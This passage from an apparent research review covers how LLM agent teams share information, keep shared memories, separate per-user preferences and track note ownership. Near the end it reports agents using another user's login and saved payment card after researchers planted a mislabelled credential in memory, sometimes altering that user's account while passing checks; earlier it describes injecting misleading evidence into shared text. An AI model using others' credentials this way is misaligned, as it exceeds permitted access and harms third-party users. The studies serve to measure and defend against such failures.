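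Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message, to test whether the agents had trouble sharing the facts or combining them. On a sample of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could easily combine the facts but had not been sharing them. They did not know that their information differed, and they tended to agree on the answer that their common facts suggested.

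Telling the agents that their information differed helped only somewhat. On the three tasks used to test instructions, GPT-4.1 groups reached 36.7% accuracy when told this, and 46.7% when told to share everything. It worked much better to require each agent, for two rounds, to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80%, without anyone telling the agents that they had different information.

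The 30.1% does not estimate how often ordinary teams fail, because the researchers generated most of the tasks automatically and kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually got right when given all the facts and wrong when given only some. The 15 models also all date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%.

### Knowing whom to ask

Disclosing everything is practical when each agent has a few facts, but not when each has thousands of pages. A group can instead keep a record of which agent knows what, which psychologists call a transactive memory. The system in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) stores a profile of each agent's abilities and a list of which teams suit which tasks, and uses both to assign work. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) replaces the full transcript with a running summary of what the agents agree on, which agents seem to be experts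 in what, and which questions remain open.

The TeamGym experiments show why such a record could be useful, and also that choosing the right agent is not enough. In some of the financial problems, one participant had all but one of the needed facts. A coordinator nearly always called on that participant, but often asked such a narrow question that the participant reported only some of its facts. Listing the topics of the participant's facts, with an instruction to report on each, reduced this loss.

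More messages can also make a decision worse. In a set of tax problems, some participants had long source documents but none of the facts that mattered. The model making the final decision succeeded 21.2% of the time when it read everyone's messages, and 68.9% of the time when Park and colleagues deleted these participants' messages and changed nothing else.

### When a common board helps

Pooling is most useful when agents face the same problem and none has enough evidence to solve it alone. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer et al., 2026) tested this with groups of five copies of the same model. Each copy worked in a private workspace and had to predict the outputs of eight unknown mathematical functions after trying only a few inputs for each. Some groups also had a shared message board. The instructions mentioned the board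 but did not tell the agents to use it, and each agent's stated objective was its own score.

When all five agents had the same eight functions and each agent could try eight inputs per function, pooling their results could give them up to 40 per function instead of eight. With the board, the average score of Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average gets about 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.113 and 0.104. Most of the other ten models gained little or nothing, and several never posted on the board.

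The gains depended on how much the agents' tasks overlapped. For Sol and Astra, they were largest when all the functions were the same, and they largely disappeared when each agent could try 32 inputs per function, which gave it enough evidence of its own. With 16 inputs, groups of Sol agents posted about the same number of messages before reading any from others, whether or not they shared functions. After that, they posted another 31.8 messages on average if all their functions were the same, and another 7.7 if none were. In one group with no shared functions, an agent replied to an offer to pool results by saying that the values did not match, then finished alone.

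These agents had no reason to mislead one another and lost nothing by posting. But the buyer and seller could each lose money by posting their limits, so the experiment doesn't support giving them a common board.

### Errors that the current question does not reveal

A shared record can also contain mistakes that go unnoticed. Suppose a disaster-response team's record is right about the north side of a city but wrong about the east. The team can answer a question about the north correctly, and the error will remain until someone asks about the east.

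Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, measured this in medical and disaster-response problems. They divided correct information among several agents, gave one agent misleading evidence, and added misleading statements to the text that all the agents shared. Across seven models and three sets of problems, the groups answered an average of 64.7% of the questions correctly, but averaged only 43.1% on reconstructing what was true, which was scored on keeping correct facts and removing false ones.

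Dividing even correct information caused part of the damage. In that case, the reconstruction score fell by about 34%, while accuracy on the questions fell by only 7% to 12%. This is the pattern to expect from a memory that keeps only what the current decision needs.

Wan and colleagues improved the record by changing the order of work. Their method first compares the agents' private evidence, without showing the agents the shared text, to find the unreliable source. It then checks each statement in that text against the remaining sources, and finally answers the question. This raised the reconstruction score by 83% on average and accuracy on the questions by 18%, relative to the ordinary procedure. In the main tests exactly one agent was unreliable, which made it easier to find than it might be in practice.

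### What to share and what to keep with one user

Many language-model agents work for more than one user. Advice about a programming tool may help every user, but one user's preferred date format will be wrong for another. Agents with a shared memory can therefore perform better on tasks while losing track of what each user wants.

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, tested this with five simulated users and seven agents. Besides doing tasks such as fixing code and editing spreadsheets, the agents had to write a summary document that followed each user's preferences, such as those for file names and section order. The users stated these preferences only in the first round, so the agents later had to rely on memory. The researchers' system, MIXUA, files each note under one of four headings: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or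 everyone.

| Memory | Gain in tasks passed, in points | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11% |
| One common store | 11.5 | 11% |
| A separate store for each pair of user and agent | 4.3 | 80% |
| Four headings (MIXUA) | 12.8 to 16.3 | 80% to 90% |

The common store worked well for the tasks, but for the preferences it was no better than having no memory. Its notes could have named the user they applied to, and a version that recorded users' private material still followed only 15% of the preferences. A common store can in principle hold everything that separate stores hold, but this system did not reliably write the right notes and find them again.

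Wang and colleagues also gave agents the wrong user's notes. The agents passed as many tasks as before, but followed only 21% to 33% of their actual user's preferences, compared with 76% to 95% with the right notes. Unlike knowledge of how to do the tasks, knowledge of what one user wanted did not carry over to another.

Two of the four headings mattered more than the others. Removing the notes for everyone cut the gain in tasks from 15.3 points to 9.0. Removing the notes for one user with any agent cut the preferences followed from 90% to 81%. Removing either of the other two headings changed little in the main tests.

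*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that separates shared from user-specific memory by limiting what the shared notes contain. A shared note describes how to do a task and which preferences to look up, and the agent then finds those preferences in its own user's memory. For example, a note might include an instruction to check the user's naming convention before writing code, without specifying the convention. Such a note works like the couriers' instruction "open the door in front of you".

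In tests with four models, sharing notes of this kind improved average scores on web browsing, personal assistance and coding, though some gains were very small. The researchers also let agents retrieve other users' preferences, labelled as optional hints. Every model then scored lower on average on the personal and coding tasks than it did with ShareMem. On coding, Gemma 4 scored 50.1 out of 100 with the extra preferences and 57.6 without them. For DeepSeek the difference was only about one point, so the size of the harm depends on the model.

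### Whose note is it?

If one store holds notes about several people, an agent has to know whom each note concerns and whom it is working for now. The meaning of a word in a question can also depend on who asks it. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions about simulated workplace conversations, gives the example of "token", which means a unit of text to people who work on language and a login credential to people who design systems. The best memory system tested answered 46.0% of the questions correctly, and a simple keyword search answered 43.2%. These scores are for unusually hard cases, because the benchmark kept only questions that a basic search-based agent got wrong.

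More recent designs record such details explicitly. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) tracks who said what and about whom, and reached 47.9% on the same benchmark. *MAP-Graph* (2026) stores each note with its owner, a rule about who may see it, and a list of its sources.

The clearest evidence that ownership matters comes from *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026), which studied agents that use shopping, email and payment accounts in a simulated environment with 99 users. When the agents drew on a store of everyone's logins, another user's login turned up for 84.7% of the accounts they needed, but the agents rarely used it and in some tests never did.

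To create a risky case, the researchers then removed the current user's login for one account from the agent's memory and replaced it with another user's valid login, worded as if it belonged to the current user. Each of the seven models used the wrong login in at least 28 of 35 runs. In some runs the models also changed the other user's account, and a few of those runs passed the environment's official check. In one run, the agent bought the right earbuds but paid with someone else's saved card.

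When So and colleagues described the logins as notes from earlier sessions, naming the owner in each line reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The notes were otherwise identical. The name helps because the prompt also says who the current user is. Without that, the agent couldn't tell whether a login belonged to the current user.

The position of the name also mattered. Adding it as a tag at the end of a line stopped the misuse completely in one model but barely affected it in two others. Naming owners also slightly reduced performance. Agents with entirely correct memories completed three to five fewer tasks per model. If a note wrongly named the current user as the owner, much of the misuse came back. So and colleagues therefore recommend taking the owner's name from a verified source and using it alongside controls on which notes an agent can read.
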